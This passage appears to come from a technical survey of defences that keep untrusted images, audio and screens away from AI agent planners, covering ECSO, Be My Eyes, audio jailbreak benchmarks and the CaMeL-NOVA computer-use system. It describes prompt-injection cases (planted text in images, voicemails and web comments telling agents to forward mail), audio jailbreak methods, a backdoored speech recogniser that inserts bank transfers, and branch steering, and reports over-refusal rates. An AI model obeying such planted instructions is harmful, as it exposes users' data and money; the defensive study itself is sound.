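ECSO removes the image only from its last step. The same model gives the first answer, judges that answer and writes the caption, all with the image in its context. The supervisor model in the oncology study had the same weakness. If a model running ECSO could send mail or execute code, an instruction in the image could take effect at step 1, before any check. If the image also led the model to reply "no" at step 2, the image would never be removed.

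ECSO also defends against a different attacker, the user who hides a forbidden request in a picture. Step 2 checks whether the answer is harmful, unsafe or unethical. If a line printed on a receipt leads an assistant to report the wrong total, the user has been cheated, but the answer is only a number and contains nothing for the check to flag.

ECSO works best when the caption repeats the harmful words in the image, because the model learned in safety training to refuse such words when they arrive as text. A quarantine requires the opposite, since the words must not reach the planner. A caption that copied "forward the user's mail to this address" from a receipt would work well for ECSO, but in a quarantine it would deliver the attack to a planner that can send mail.

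### A text-only reasoner with a vision model to question

*Be My Eyes* and *SeeingEye* use separate models to describe the image and to reason about it. This is meant to avoid the expense of training a large model to handle images. Strong text-only models already exist, and a small vision model might describe the images for them.

In *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), only the perception model receives the image and the question at the start. The reasoner queries it for the problem, and the perception model sends back the question and a description of the image. The reasoner then works on the problem and queries the perception model for any details it lacks. After at most five turns, the perception model writes the final answer based on the discussion.

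One of their examples is a botanical drawing with a question about the plant's identity. The small perception model, working alone, mistook the long narrow leaves for grass. In the joint system, it described the leaves, flowers and roots and added that the plant was probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. Because sedges often grow in such places, the reasoner chose the sedge family, which was correct. The perception model could detect the relevant features but lacked the botanical knowledge to use them.

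Huang and colleagues trained the perception model on conversations in which GPT-4o played both parts. They then tested two reasoners, DeepSeek-R1, which accepts only text, and GPT-4o with its image input switched off. The benchmarks are MMMU (college-level questions with pictures), MMMU Pro (a harder version without the questions models can answer from text alone), MathVista (mathematics with charts and diagrams) and MathVision (competition problems). The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the perception model.

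| System | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, with images | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o, no images | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o, questioning the perception model | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o, with images | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no images | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, questioning the perception model | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |

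In the main result, DeepSeek-R1 with a small helper beat GPT-4o on three of the four benchmarks, but this partly reflects a difference in the two models' reasoning ability. On MathVision, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher without any images than GPT-4o did with them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the fairer comparison would be with a DeepSeek-R1 trained to accept images, which they didn't have.

The three GPT-4o rows better show how much accuracy is lost by keeping images out, because the reasoner is the same model in all three. By questioning a perception model, GPT-4o recovered about 80% of the accuracy it lost without images on MMMU, and 75% on MMMU Pro. On MathVista, it scored slightly higher this way than with direct access to the images. The perception model was already about as good as GPT-4o on that benchmark, and its extra training had used computer-generated charts and diagrams.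 But the researchers also found a sizeable number of MMMU Pro questions that GPT-4o answered correctly from the image and got wrong through the perception model, often because the perception model had misperceived something or failed to convey it.

*SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller system that pairs a 3-billion-parameter perception model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) with an 8-billion-parameter text-only reasoner (Qwen3-8B). The perception model can use tools to read lettering or enlarge part of the image, and it revises its description after each use. The reasoner then either answers or sends back a note about what is missing, and the exchange lasts at most three rounds. In one example, the question is which animal appears on a poster. The first description mentions only a church building. The perception model then divides the image into a grid of 16 squares, enlarges the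 one with the poster and adds that it shows a person holding a dove.

Their system answered 60.8% of MMMU questions correctly, against 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision model with nearly three times as many parameters as the pair together, and 55.0% for GPT-4o-mini. It also scored higher on MMMU-Pro, but on MIA-Bench, which tests complicated instructions about images, it scored 84.1% and the two larger models about 90%. The MMMU lead also deserves some caution because SeeingEye can make several passes over each question. When the researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter model a similar budget by taking its best of three runs, it scored 60.7% at about the same average cost per question, 1.2 cents. The main comparison also has no score for the 8-billion-parameter reasoner without images, so it doesn't show how many questions that model could have answered from the text alone.

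### What a description leaves out

In the simplest arrangement, a perception model D describes the image *i* without knowing the question *q*, and the reasoner R answers from the description:

*a* = R(*q*, D(*i*))

If two images produce the same description, R has to treat them as the same image, however well it reasons.

A model might accurately describe a floor plan as "a flat with ten rooms and a central corridor", but this leaves out how the rooms connect. Any of the 45 pairs of rooms might share a door, and every door has a width. Someone who uses a wheelchair might ask whether they can get from the bedroom to the bathroom without passing through a narrow door. The answer depends on perhaps three or four of these details, and a model that describes the plan without being given the question has no basis for selecting them.

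Charts can do better if the describer writes out the data. A line chart of two products' monthly sales over three years has 72 values. A perception model that reads them all accurately can list them in a table, which would replace the chart for most purposes. A reader given only a caption such as "both products grew, and B overtook A in the second year" can work out which product was ahead just after the lines crossed, but not the size of the gap in a particular month.

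Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, measured this loss with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. They removed questions that a text-only model could answer from the question alone. A multimodal model then described each image without knowing the questions, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered them from the description. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy this method lost compared with letting the multimodal model answer from the image. The last column covers the kinds of scenes a robot would have to deal with.

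| Model describing the image | Everyday photos | Documents | Shopping pages | Robot scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, so the questions weren't hard for a model that could see them. Some of the loss may come from Qwen2.5-72B misreading good descriptions, since the describer and the reader were different models. But the losses differ greatly even though the reader was the same in every row. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart on questions about the images, but their captions were 17.2 points apart in usefulness. A designer therefore can't choose a perception model only by how well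 it answers questions about images.

Longer descriptions help only up to a point. Increasing the length from 21 words to 317 raised scores by about 34 points on average, but increasing it further to 471 added less than half a point. A prompt that listed everything a good description should cover made results worse in 23 of 25 categories, because the models tended to answer each item with a short, empty phrase. Yang and colleagues conclude that short captions of documents omit details the model has detected, whereas in robot scenes the models often fail to detect the necessary details, so longer descriptions can't supply them.

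Researchers now use the same testing method to compare captioning methods. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) applies it to charts and scanned documents, again with a text-only model whose only visual information is the caption.

### Follow-up questions and the free-text channel

Giving the perception model the question, so that *a* = R(*q*, D(*i*, *q*)), removes much of the guesswork about what to describe. In an example from Gou and colleagues, a general caption of an image with two elephants left out where they were standing, and the model answered wrongly. When the caption prompt included the question, the caption gave the elephants' positions and the model answered correctly.

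On a hard problem, the details the reasoner needs may become clear only after it starts work. For the floor plan, it might first request a list of the doors that open off the corridor, then the width of one of them. Huang and colleagues tested how much such exchanges matter by limiting the perception model to one response. GPT-4o's scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points on the four benchmarks, so on these tests a single description written with the question in mind was nearly as effective as repeated exchanges.

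Zhang, Liu and colleagues report a larger benefit from more rounds, with scores rising from 34.2% with one round to 44.6% with three. They label these scores as results on the Vision part of MMMU-Pro, but their main table lists the full system at 33.3% on that part and 44.6% on the standard part. More rounds probably helped, but the size of the gain is unclear.

Some visual information was hard to put into words, even over a long exchange. When Huang and colleagues prepared their training conversations, they gave GPT-4o up to eight attempts at each question and discarded the questions it never solved. They explain that the visual content in those questions was typically too complex or abstract to convey in text.

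In a quarantine, each extra reply gives text in the image another chance to reach the reasoner. A message in Be My Eyes can run to 2,048 tokens, enough to copy out a long set of instructions. A planted sentence in one reply can also affect what the reasoner asks next. The perception model in Be My Eyes gives the reasoner its task and writes the final answer, so an attacker who deceived it could change the question or the answer without influencing the reasoner. A quarantine's planner would instead need to receive the user's request directly and keep control of the result.

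SeeingEye passes its descriptions in what Zhang, Liu and colleagues call a "Structured Intermediate Representation", but two of its three fields, the description and the reasoner's request for more information, are free text. The third is a confidence level restricted to low, mid or high. The reasoner also has tools, including web search and a code interpreter, so an instruction copied into the description would reach a model that can act on it. The experiments on both systems measured accuracy, and in SeeingEye's case cost, but not resistance to attack.

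The separation still gives the reasoner some protection. Because the reasoner has no image encoder, an adversarial perturbation can affect it only through the words that the perception model writes. But a perturbation can falsify those words, as the forced password caption showed. Speech transcripts raise a similar problem for audio.

A program can also write the description, which leaves less room for planted text. In *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026), fixed vision modules analyse a scene, a deterministic program turns their output into a compact text, and an ordinary text-only model answers questions from it. The design is meant to make small models more useful on robots and similar machines, not to provide security. Still, a sentence on a poster shouldn't get into the text unless one of the modules reads lettering and the program includes the result. However, the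 model receives no information about anything in the scene that the program wasn't written to report.

### When the harm is in the picture itself

ECSO depends on turning the harmful part of an image into words that a safety-trained model will refuse. Zhang, Ge and colleagues studied cases where this fails, which they call Visual Exclusivity, and presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. The typed question sounds innocent, and the image is a genuine floor plan, technical drawing or similar picture with no hidden message. The harm comes from working out how the things in the picture fit together and using that for the user's purpose.

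A case must meet three conditions to count. The question alone must not be enough to get the harmful answer. A capable multimodal model must be able to produce the answer from the question and the image. A text-only model must be unable to produce it from the question and an image description of at most 512 tokens. The researchers assembled 440 such cases and trained an automated attacker to pursue them over several turns. The attacker got harmful answers that used details from the image in 46.3% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.8% against GPT-5. Direct requests succeeded in 8.4% and 0.6% of cases, respectively.

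A short caption would withhold the details the malicious user needs, but it would withhold the same details from a surveyor or a fire officer with a legitimate question about the building, so the third condition does not clearly favour replacing images with captions. The 512-token limit is also part of the definition, and a real system need not follow it. The perception model in Be My Eyes can write four times as much in one message and then answer follow-up questions.

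It follows that a description good enough for the surveyor would also carry the harmful content, though Zhang, Ge and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The details can be identical in the two cases, and only the user's purpose differs. Dividing the work between two models doesn't reveal that purpose and could make it harder to recognise, because the perception model may receive only narrow questions about doors and distances while the reasoner never receives the picture.

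## Speech: transcribing first, or letting the model hear

A transcript replaces speech with text, as a caption replaces an image, but it usually leaves out less that matters because most of a spoken request is in the words. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides voice systems into two kinds. In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text-only language model answers it, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. In an end-to-end system, the language model receives the sound itself as vectors or tokens.

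A cascade resembles a quarantine because a separate model transcribes the audio and cannot take actions. But the transcript is free text, and the planner usually receives it as if the user had typed it.

### One request by two routes

Suppose someone says to an assistant, in a worried voice, "Cancel tomorrow's appointment with Dr Lane", while a radio plays in the background.

In a cascade, the recogniser turns the recording into those six words. The planner receives them along with the developer's instructions and a list of tools, finds the appointment in the calendar and deletes it. It then writes a short confirmation for the synthesiser to speak. The planner gets no information about the worried tone, the speaker's accent or the music. But if the radio presenter is loud enough, the recogniser may transcribe the presenter too, and a plain transcript doesn't mark where the user's words end.

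End-to-end systems come in two types. Continuous models turn short stretches of sound into vectors, much as LLaVA does with image patches. Discrete models convert each stretch into one of a fixed set of audio tokens, which the language model handles like extra words in its vocabulary. In both types, the speaker's tone and accent and any background sound, such as a radio, enter the reasoning context along with the request.

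Some agents mix the two designs. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, includes a "hybrid" type whose language model receives raw audio. For security purposes, this type should be grouped with the end-to-end systems.

### What the transcript removes and what it lets through

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a formula for what a transcript loses:

Δ*I* = *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*)

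Here *A* is the audio, *T* the transcript and *Y* the correct answer to a task. *I*(*A*; *Y*) measures how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the answer, and *I*(*T*; *Y*) does the same for the transcript. Billa calls the difference the acoustic surplus. It is close to zero for deciding what a news item is about and larger for detecting sarcasm.

Attacks that work through sound instead of words depend on information that a transcript discards, including pitch, emotion, echo and music. Transcription also removes most adversarial perturbations aimed at a language model's audio encoder. As with image descriptions, a perturbation can then affect the planner only by changing the words it receives.

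Any clearly spoken instruction will survive transcription. If a caller leaves a voicemail telling AI assistants to forward the user's messages to a stranger, the transcript will contain that sentence. A system like CaMeL could at least label the transcript as untrusted because it came from a voicemail. A live microphone is harder to handle because the user's request and a stranger's voice can arrive in the same recording.

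*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested attacks in which someone adds spoken instructions while the user is still talking. It tried 2,160 generated attack recordings on 11 agents that accept audio. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro Preview 69.1% of the time on average. A prototype defence that separates the sound sources and checks them for consistency worked better than warnings in the prompt, but raised more false alarms when several people were speaking.

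### Attacks on the recogniser

Before end-to-end models became common, researchers had found ways to make speech recognisers produce wrong transcripts, including by hiding perturbations in songs. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that attackers could adapt some of these methods to cascades, so that the recogniser transcribes the audio as a jailbreak while people nearby hear something harmless.

An attacker may also tamper with the recogniser before anyone installs it. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers trained speech models to add a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript whenever one specific person spoke. They passed the transcript to an ordinary agent as the user's message, and the agent could make the transfer in a simulated environment. How often it did depended on both the agent and the compromised speech model. The attacker didn't need access to the victim's audio at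 the time of the attack, because the victim's normal speech activated the hidden behaviour.

Willison's design and CaMeL both assume that the planner receives the user's request from a trusted source. In a voice assistant, the request comes from the recogniser rather than the user's keyboard, so the designer has to trust the recogniser even if it has no tools. The assistant could show the user the transcript before any consequential action, much as Trail of Bits recommends for shrunken images, but this makes speaking less convenient.

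### The same attacks on both designs

*'From Prompt to Perturbation'* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems against a black-box attacker, a malicious user who wants answers to 21 harmful questions and doesn't know which design a system uses. The attack places each question in a fictional setting among harmless ones, converts the text to speech, and adds noise, echo or changes of speed. Software then revises the wording and sound over several rounds, based on what has worked. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

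| System | Design | Spoken jailbreak, clean audio | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Qwen2-7B | Cascaded | 30.7 | 83.4 |
| DuplexCascade | Cascaded | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | End-to-end | 28.1 | 88.3 |
| SALMONN-7B | End-to-end | 35.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 22.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Commercial service | 13.6 | 80.7 |

The first and third rows are the closest to a controlled comparison, because Qwen2-Audio is also built on Qwen2-7B. The cascade's advantage is only about five percentage points. Removing the sound probably helps so little because the transcript still contains the fictional setting and the harmless questions.

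The paper also reports that end-to-end systems such as Qwen2-Audio typically failed within two to four rounds, while cascades often took five to seven. Its detailed results show a less consistent difference. Qwen2-Audio took 3.2 rounds on average and the Whisper cascade 4.2, but SALMONN, an end-to-end system, and DuplexCascade, a cascade, both took 5.2.

A spoken jailbreak with background noise succeeded 77.6% of the time against the Whisper cascade, even though its language model never received the noise. Some of the increase over clean audio may come from the wording, which the software was also revising in the noisy runs, and recognition errors may have contributed too. Chen, Song and colleagues found that plain harmful requests succeeded more often when spoken than when typed, even on FunAudioLLM, which is a cascade. They suspect that small errors from speech synthesis and recognition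 interfere with the text model's safety training.

Huang, Li and colleagues repeated the attack by playing the recordings from a phone to a laptop 1.5 metres away. It still succeeded in roughly 75% to 83% of attempts on the three systems tested. These results concern users who attack their own assistant, so they provide little evidence of how well a cascade protects an honest user from a stranger.

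### How often attacks on end-to-end models succeed

Chen, Song and colleagues first tried reading existing text jailbreaks aloud. Those written in ordinary sentences worked on FunAudioLLM. One that relies on gibberish didn't, because a synthesiser can't pronounce all of it and a recogniser doesn't transcribe words that don't exist. On end-to-end models, spoken jailbreaks succeeded only 9.1% of the time on average, compared with 42.7% for text jailbreaks on text models. Much of this apparent resistance arose because the recordings were too long for the models, some of whose encoders accept at most 30 seconds of audio.

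The researchers then used the models' gradients to compute adversarial sounds. In one test, the attacker was the user and wanted harmful answers; success rates ranged from 46% to 100% across the continuous models. In another, an honest user asked a normal question, and a nearby attacker played a sound just after it to make the assistant reply with a fixed insult and refuse to help. This worked nearly every time on most of the models, and half a second was enough for most types of sound. The difference in success rates is probably due in large part to the fact that forcing one fixed sentence is easier than obtaining detailed harmful instructions.

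The second attack also worked with music or sound effects that contained no words. A recogniser should produce no text from such a sound, so a cascade would remove it unless the attack also fooled the recogniser. Another version contained a spoken command for the model to ignore the user, which a cascade would pass on as text. Against GPT-4o-Audio, whose gradients the researchers didn't have, the second attack succeeded in 13% to 34% of attempts.

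*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 audio models using 246 harmful requests. Without any jailbreak, the models complied on average with 21.5% of the spoken requests and 17.0% of the typed ones. The strongest audio attack raised the rate to 96.2%. Compliance with the plain spoken requests varied widely between models, with GPT-4o-Audio at 3.3% and LLaMA-Omni at 58.9%.

### Does text safety carry over to sound?

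LLaMA-Omni, which uses a continuous encoder, complied with only 9.6% of the same requests in text, so most of its safety training did not carry over to speech. Peng and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when the requests were typed but a single group when they were spoken.

GLM-4-Voice converts each 0.08 seconds of sound into a discrete token and was trained on sequences that interleave audio and text. Its rates were almost equal for text (18.7%) and audio (19.5%). Peng and colleagues conclude that discrete tokens with interleaved training transfer safety from text to audio better than continuous encoders do, unless developers correct the mismatch in training.

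The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The detailed analysis covers three models, and the third, Qwen2-Audio, has a continuous encoder yet complied with only 6.9% of typed requests and 7.3% of spoken ones. Another table in the paper lists a 26.4% rate for GLM-4-Voice on plain spoken requests, which would widen its gap to nearly eight points. Good transfer also preserves the text model's existing weaknesses, and GLM-4-Voice complied more often than Qwen2-Audio with both typed and spoken requests.

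### Defending a model that still receives the sound

In their survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by what they change: the meaning of the words, the manner of speaking, the recorded signal, or the model's internal representations. They tested five attacks of the first three kinds on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. As defences, they tried a filter called VoiceShield, which screens the audio first, and a system prompt that tells the model to be careful.

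| Defence | Plain harmful request | Fictional framing | Best of 20 ways of speaking | Overall average | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 16.2% | 44.1% | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 0.3% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 6.4% | 46.1% |

The defensive prompt cut the average success rate by 73.9%, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. That average includes the plain requests. Without them, the prompt cut the rate from 28.0% to 7.7%, about the same relative reduction.

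In the most successful attack, the attacker tries up to 20 versions of a request with different voices, accents, emotions and languages, and needs only one to work. VoiceShield hardly affected it. A cascade with an accurate recogniser would turn all the versions in one language into nearly the same text, so the attacker would gain little from changing the voice. Changing the language could still help the attacker, and the fictional framing would remain in the transcript. Feng and colleagues didn't test cascades, so how much one would reduce the attack's success remains unmeasured.

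Peng and colleagues tested LLaMA-Guard, a separate model that checks the answer before the user receives it, as a defence. It lowered the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 35.7% with little effect on ordinary question answering. The best defensive prompt they tested lowered the rate to 34.1% but reduced accuracy by up to 6.3%. The strongest audio attack still succeeded more than three quarters of the time against either defence.

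### What cascades cost in use

Amazon built a voice coach that lets managers rehearse difficult conversations with a simulated employee. In *Conversation Coach*, Wu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) compared two versions. One used the end-to-end model Nova Sonic 2, and the other used a cascade of Amazon Transcribe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon Polly.

| | End-to-end | Cascaded |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait before the reply starts | 1.4 s | 4.2 s |
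| Wait at the 99th percentile | 2.8 s | 7.6 s |
| Estimated cost of a ten-turn session | $0.05 | $0.39 |

Nova Sonic 2 also let users interrupt without any extra software. Amazon still deployed the cascade, which more than 40,000 managers used over six months, because it played the employee more convincingly and followed instructions better. The cascade kept most of this advantage when the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. However, they tested only one end-to-end model, and the managers' lines in the test were synthetic speech, which probably contained less emotion than real speech and so lost less when transcribed.

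Transcription accounted for only $0.02 of the cascade's $0.39, and the language model and synthesiser accounted for the rest. *X-Talk* (2025), which describes a modular voice system designed for speed, attributes most of the delay to writing and synthesising the first sentence of the reply. Its measurements exclude the half-second of silence the system waits for before deciding that the user has finished. Transcription, the step that keeps sound away from the planner, therefore adds fairly little cost or delay, and faster text models and synthesisers could remove much of the remaining delay.

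Transcription loses little accuracy on questions that depend only on words. *AzeroS* (2026) compares systems based on the Qwen2.5 models on VoiceBench, a set of tests for voice assistants. The text-only system scored 77.5, the cascade 76.1, and AzeroS, an end-to-end model, 72.9. The cascades in the comparison did poorly on AIR-Bench, where emotion, tone and speaking style matter.

A model that can hear the audio doesn't necessarily use it. Billa compared end-to-end models with cascades on recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends* and sarcasm in clips from TV shows. His strongest cascade identified 51.8% of the emotions and Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 51.9%, while three open end-to-end models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. But Gemini benefited from the audio on sarcasm, scoring 68.1% against the cascade's 60.0%.

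Billa also found evidence that some end-to-end models produce something like a transcript internally. One of them, Ultravox, usually agreed with a cascade built on the same language model when sorting news items by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time. This internal transcript doesn't protect the model as a real one would, because the rest of the sound is still in the model's context.

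Noise can even favour the cascade. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 points, while the strongest cascade's fell by 2.6. Gemini went from two points ahead in clean audio to 5.6 points behind.

Better training could make raw audio more useful to models, and discarding it a greater loss. In *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B initially answered correctly 17.4% of questions comparing speaking speeds and 25.7% of those comparing volume. Further training raised the scores to 70.7% and 58.4%, although the model became worse at summarising emotional states.

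Some of the lost information also matters for safety. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) points out that the right response to the same words can depend on the speaker's age, how urgent they sound and where they are. For example, an assistant that receives only text can't tell that a child is asking about medicines, or that other people are close enough to overhear a private message.

Transcription may drop sounds that aren't speech. If a user holds a phone up to a rattling boiler and asks what is wrong, the planner receives the question but not the rattle. Designers could add a sound classifier with a typed output, such as "alarm" or "breaking glass", but it would work only for sounds they had thought to include.

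## A computer-use agent whose planner never sees the screen

A computer-use agent operates a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen (through screenshots), moving the pointer, clicking and typing. It can therefore work in almost any program, including ones that have no interface for other software. It is the hardest kind of agent to quarantine because it needs the screen for nearly everything it does. By comparison, someone who photographs a receipt wants only a few details from the image, and a transcript keeps most of a spoken request.

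### Why a click is harder to secure than an email

CaMeL and FIDES work with tools whose names describe their effects. A call to `send_email` sends an email, and a policy can check who will receive it. The main action of a computer-use agent is `click(x, y)`, where *x* and *y* give a position on the screen. The same click could log the user in, delete a file or open an attacker's website, depending on what is at that position. A policy that receives only the two coordinates can't distinguish these outcomes.

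Ordinary agents deal with this by looking at the screen before every step. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, known as ReAct, in which the model chooses each action only after receiving the latest observation, such as a screenshot, page code or a reply from a web service. Anything a stranger has put on the screen is therefore in the model's reasoning context each time it chooses an action.

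Control-flow integrity requires the planner to settle every possible action before the first screenshot, with no information about which programs are open, where the buttons are or whether a pop-up is in the way. The number of possible screens is practically unlimited. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, argue that the task is still manageable because only a few situations are likely at any one step, and a strong model can prepare for each.

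### One program, written in advance

Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, keeps CaMeL's planner, quarantined model and interpreter. NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", which is also the order in which the planner has to arrange each part of its program:

1. **Observe.** The program asks the perception model to describe the screen, or reads the text and list of buttons that the page or operating system provides.
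2. **Verify.** A language model with a fixed prompt compares that description with a prediction the planner wrote in advance, such as "a login page is open". It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter uses the verdict to choose a branch.
3. **Act.** The program asks the perception model for the coordinates of a button or link, then clicks or types.

As in CaMeL, the planner writes the whole program before any of this happens. A simplified plan for finding a library's opening hours could look like this:

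```
screen = describe("Which program or page is open?")
if verify(screen, "the city library's website is open") != OK:
    press("Ctrl+L")                       # go to the address bar
    type_text("city library website\n")   # search for the site
    result = find("the search result for the library's own site")
    if result is not None:
        click(result)

screen = describe("Is anything covering the page?")
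if verify(screen, "a cookie banner is visible") == OK:
    button = find("the button that accepts the cookie banner")
    if button is not None:
        click(button)

link = find("a link to the opening hours")
if link is None:
    scroll("down")
    link = find("a link to visitor information")
if link is not None:
    click(link)

screen = describe("What does the page show?")
if verify(screen, "the library's opening hours are visible") == OK:
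    finish("done")
else:
    finish("failed")
```

Suppose the library's site is already open, with a cookie banner across the bottom. The first verdict is OK, so the interpreter skips the search. The second description mentions the banner, and the interpreter takes the cookie branch based on the verdict. There, `find` returns a position such as (912, 1004), which the interpreter stores as `button` and clicks. Without the banner, the interpreter would have gone straight to the link. In either case, the planner receives neither the descriptions nor the coordinates.

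Suppose a comment on the page tells AI agents to open the user's mail and forward it to a stranger. The perception model might copy the comment into `screen`, and the model that compares descriptions with predictions would then read it too. Neither model can use tools, and the program has no line that opens the mail. The attacker can still falsify a description, a verdict or a set of coordinates, and so use branch steering to take the agent to a bad destination through steps the planner wrote.

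CaMeL-NOVA also has checks against ordinary mistakes. The perception models in these experiments learned to carry out whole tasks, so they sometimes return the position of something the agent doesn't need until later. Another model compares the perception model's stated reasoning with what the plan asked it to find, and withholds the coordinates if the two don't match. The system also compares screenshots after each click, and if nothing changed, the plan can have it try again with a different description of the button.

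Foerster and colleagues leave out CaMeL's policies because a policy for clicks would first have to translate coordinates into meaningful actions. They describe this setup as a worst-case baseline, since without policies an untrusted value can determine where a click lands.

### How large the plans become

The library plan is short and assumes a browser is already open, but it has seven branches. Foerster and colleagues measured 242 CaMeL plans for AgentDojo's tasks and 886 plans for each of two versions of their own system. The simpler version has no verification step and no advice on navigating a computer. The table gives the average per plan.

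| | AgentDojo | Computer use, simpler version | Computer use, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

CaMeL-NOVA's plans contain nearly one branch per tool call, and roughly half of a plan's steps are fallbacks that aren't used in a given run. Plans for Chrome were the most complex, averaging 50.8 calls and 52.3 branches, while those for the word processor LibreOffice Writer averaged 19.2 calls and 22.6 branches.

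NOVA's instructions tell the planner to check its assumptions and prepare alternatives, which explains part of the contrast with AgentDojo. The simpler version used about four times as many tool calls as AgentDojo plans, and NOVA doubled that number. With these extra checks, first-attempt successes on 60 tasks rose from 4 for the simpler version to 25 for CaMeL-NOVA. The simpler version could change a font size or install a browser extension, but failed at tasks with several goals or many dependent edits, because one wrong assumption spoiled every later step.

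The two sets of plans also branch on different things. The paper reports that 79.4% of branches in the AgentDojo plans depend on values inside the program, such as the position in a list, although its count of branches that depend on a model's output implies that the share is about half. In CaMeL-NOVA's plans, 9.4% of branches depend on such values. The rest depend on what the perception model reported, on a verdict, or on whether an earlier click worked.

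The planner doesn't have to invent all of this for every task, because Foerster and colleagues put routines for common problems in its standing instructions. These routines deal with cookie banners, closed browsers and buttons that the first search misses, which may come up in almost any web task. The instructions also include advice about searching menus and staying on the current site. The researchers say getting the system to work took as much engineering as building a conventional computer-use agent.

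### What the OSWorld scores compare

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real operating system, in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the mail program Thunderbird. Scripts check the state of the computer at the end of all but thirty tasks. Foerster and colleagues count those thirty as passed by default, which leaves 339 that test the agent.

They first ran three undefended agents with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the 339 tasks, the open model OpenCUA-32B solved 76, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, solved 60. With the default passes included, their overall scores were 37.7%, 28.7% and 24.4%. They then used the same three models as perception models in CaMeL-NOVA. UI-TARS attempted all 339 tasks. Claude and OpenCUA each attempted the tasks they had solved undefended, plus the 60 that UI-TARS had solved.

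| Perception model and tasks | Undefended, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, its 109 solved tasks | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) in five |
| OpenCUA-32B, its 76 solved tasks | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) in five |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, its 60 solved tasks | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) in five |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all 339 scored tasks | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%) in three |

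The paper's main claim is that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from the first row and means that 62 of Claude's 109 tasks succeeded at least once in five attempts. With a single attempt, the figure is 28.4%.

Neither percentage is quite a fair comparison. Giving CaMeL-NOVA five attempts and the undefended agent one favours CaMeL-NOVA, but the choice of tasks favours the undefended agent. It had already solved all of them, so it scores 100% by definition, although it would probably fail some if it tried again. An ordinary agent's results can vary between attempts. In the Mac benchmark described in Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), the best system solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times.

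Making several attempts also helps less in practice than on a benchmark. OSWorld's scripts identify the successful attempt, but a real user would need another way to recognise it. A failed attempt may also have sent a message or changed a file before the next one starts. Foerster and colleagues call the multi-attempt scores an upper bound that assumes perfect selection. They suggest writing several plans in parallel and building a selector to choose between them, which is possible because no plan depends on an earlier one failing.

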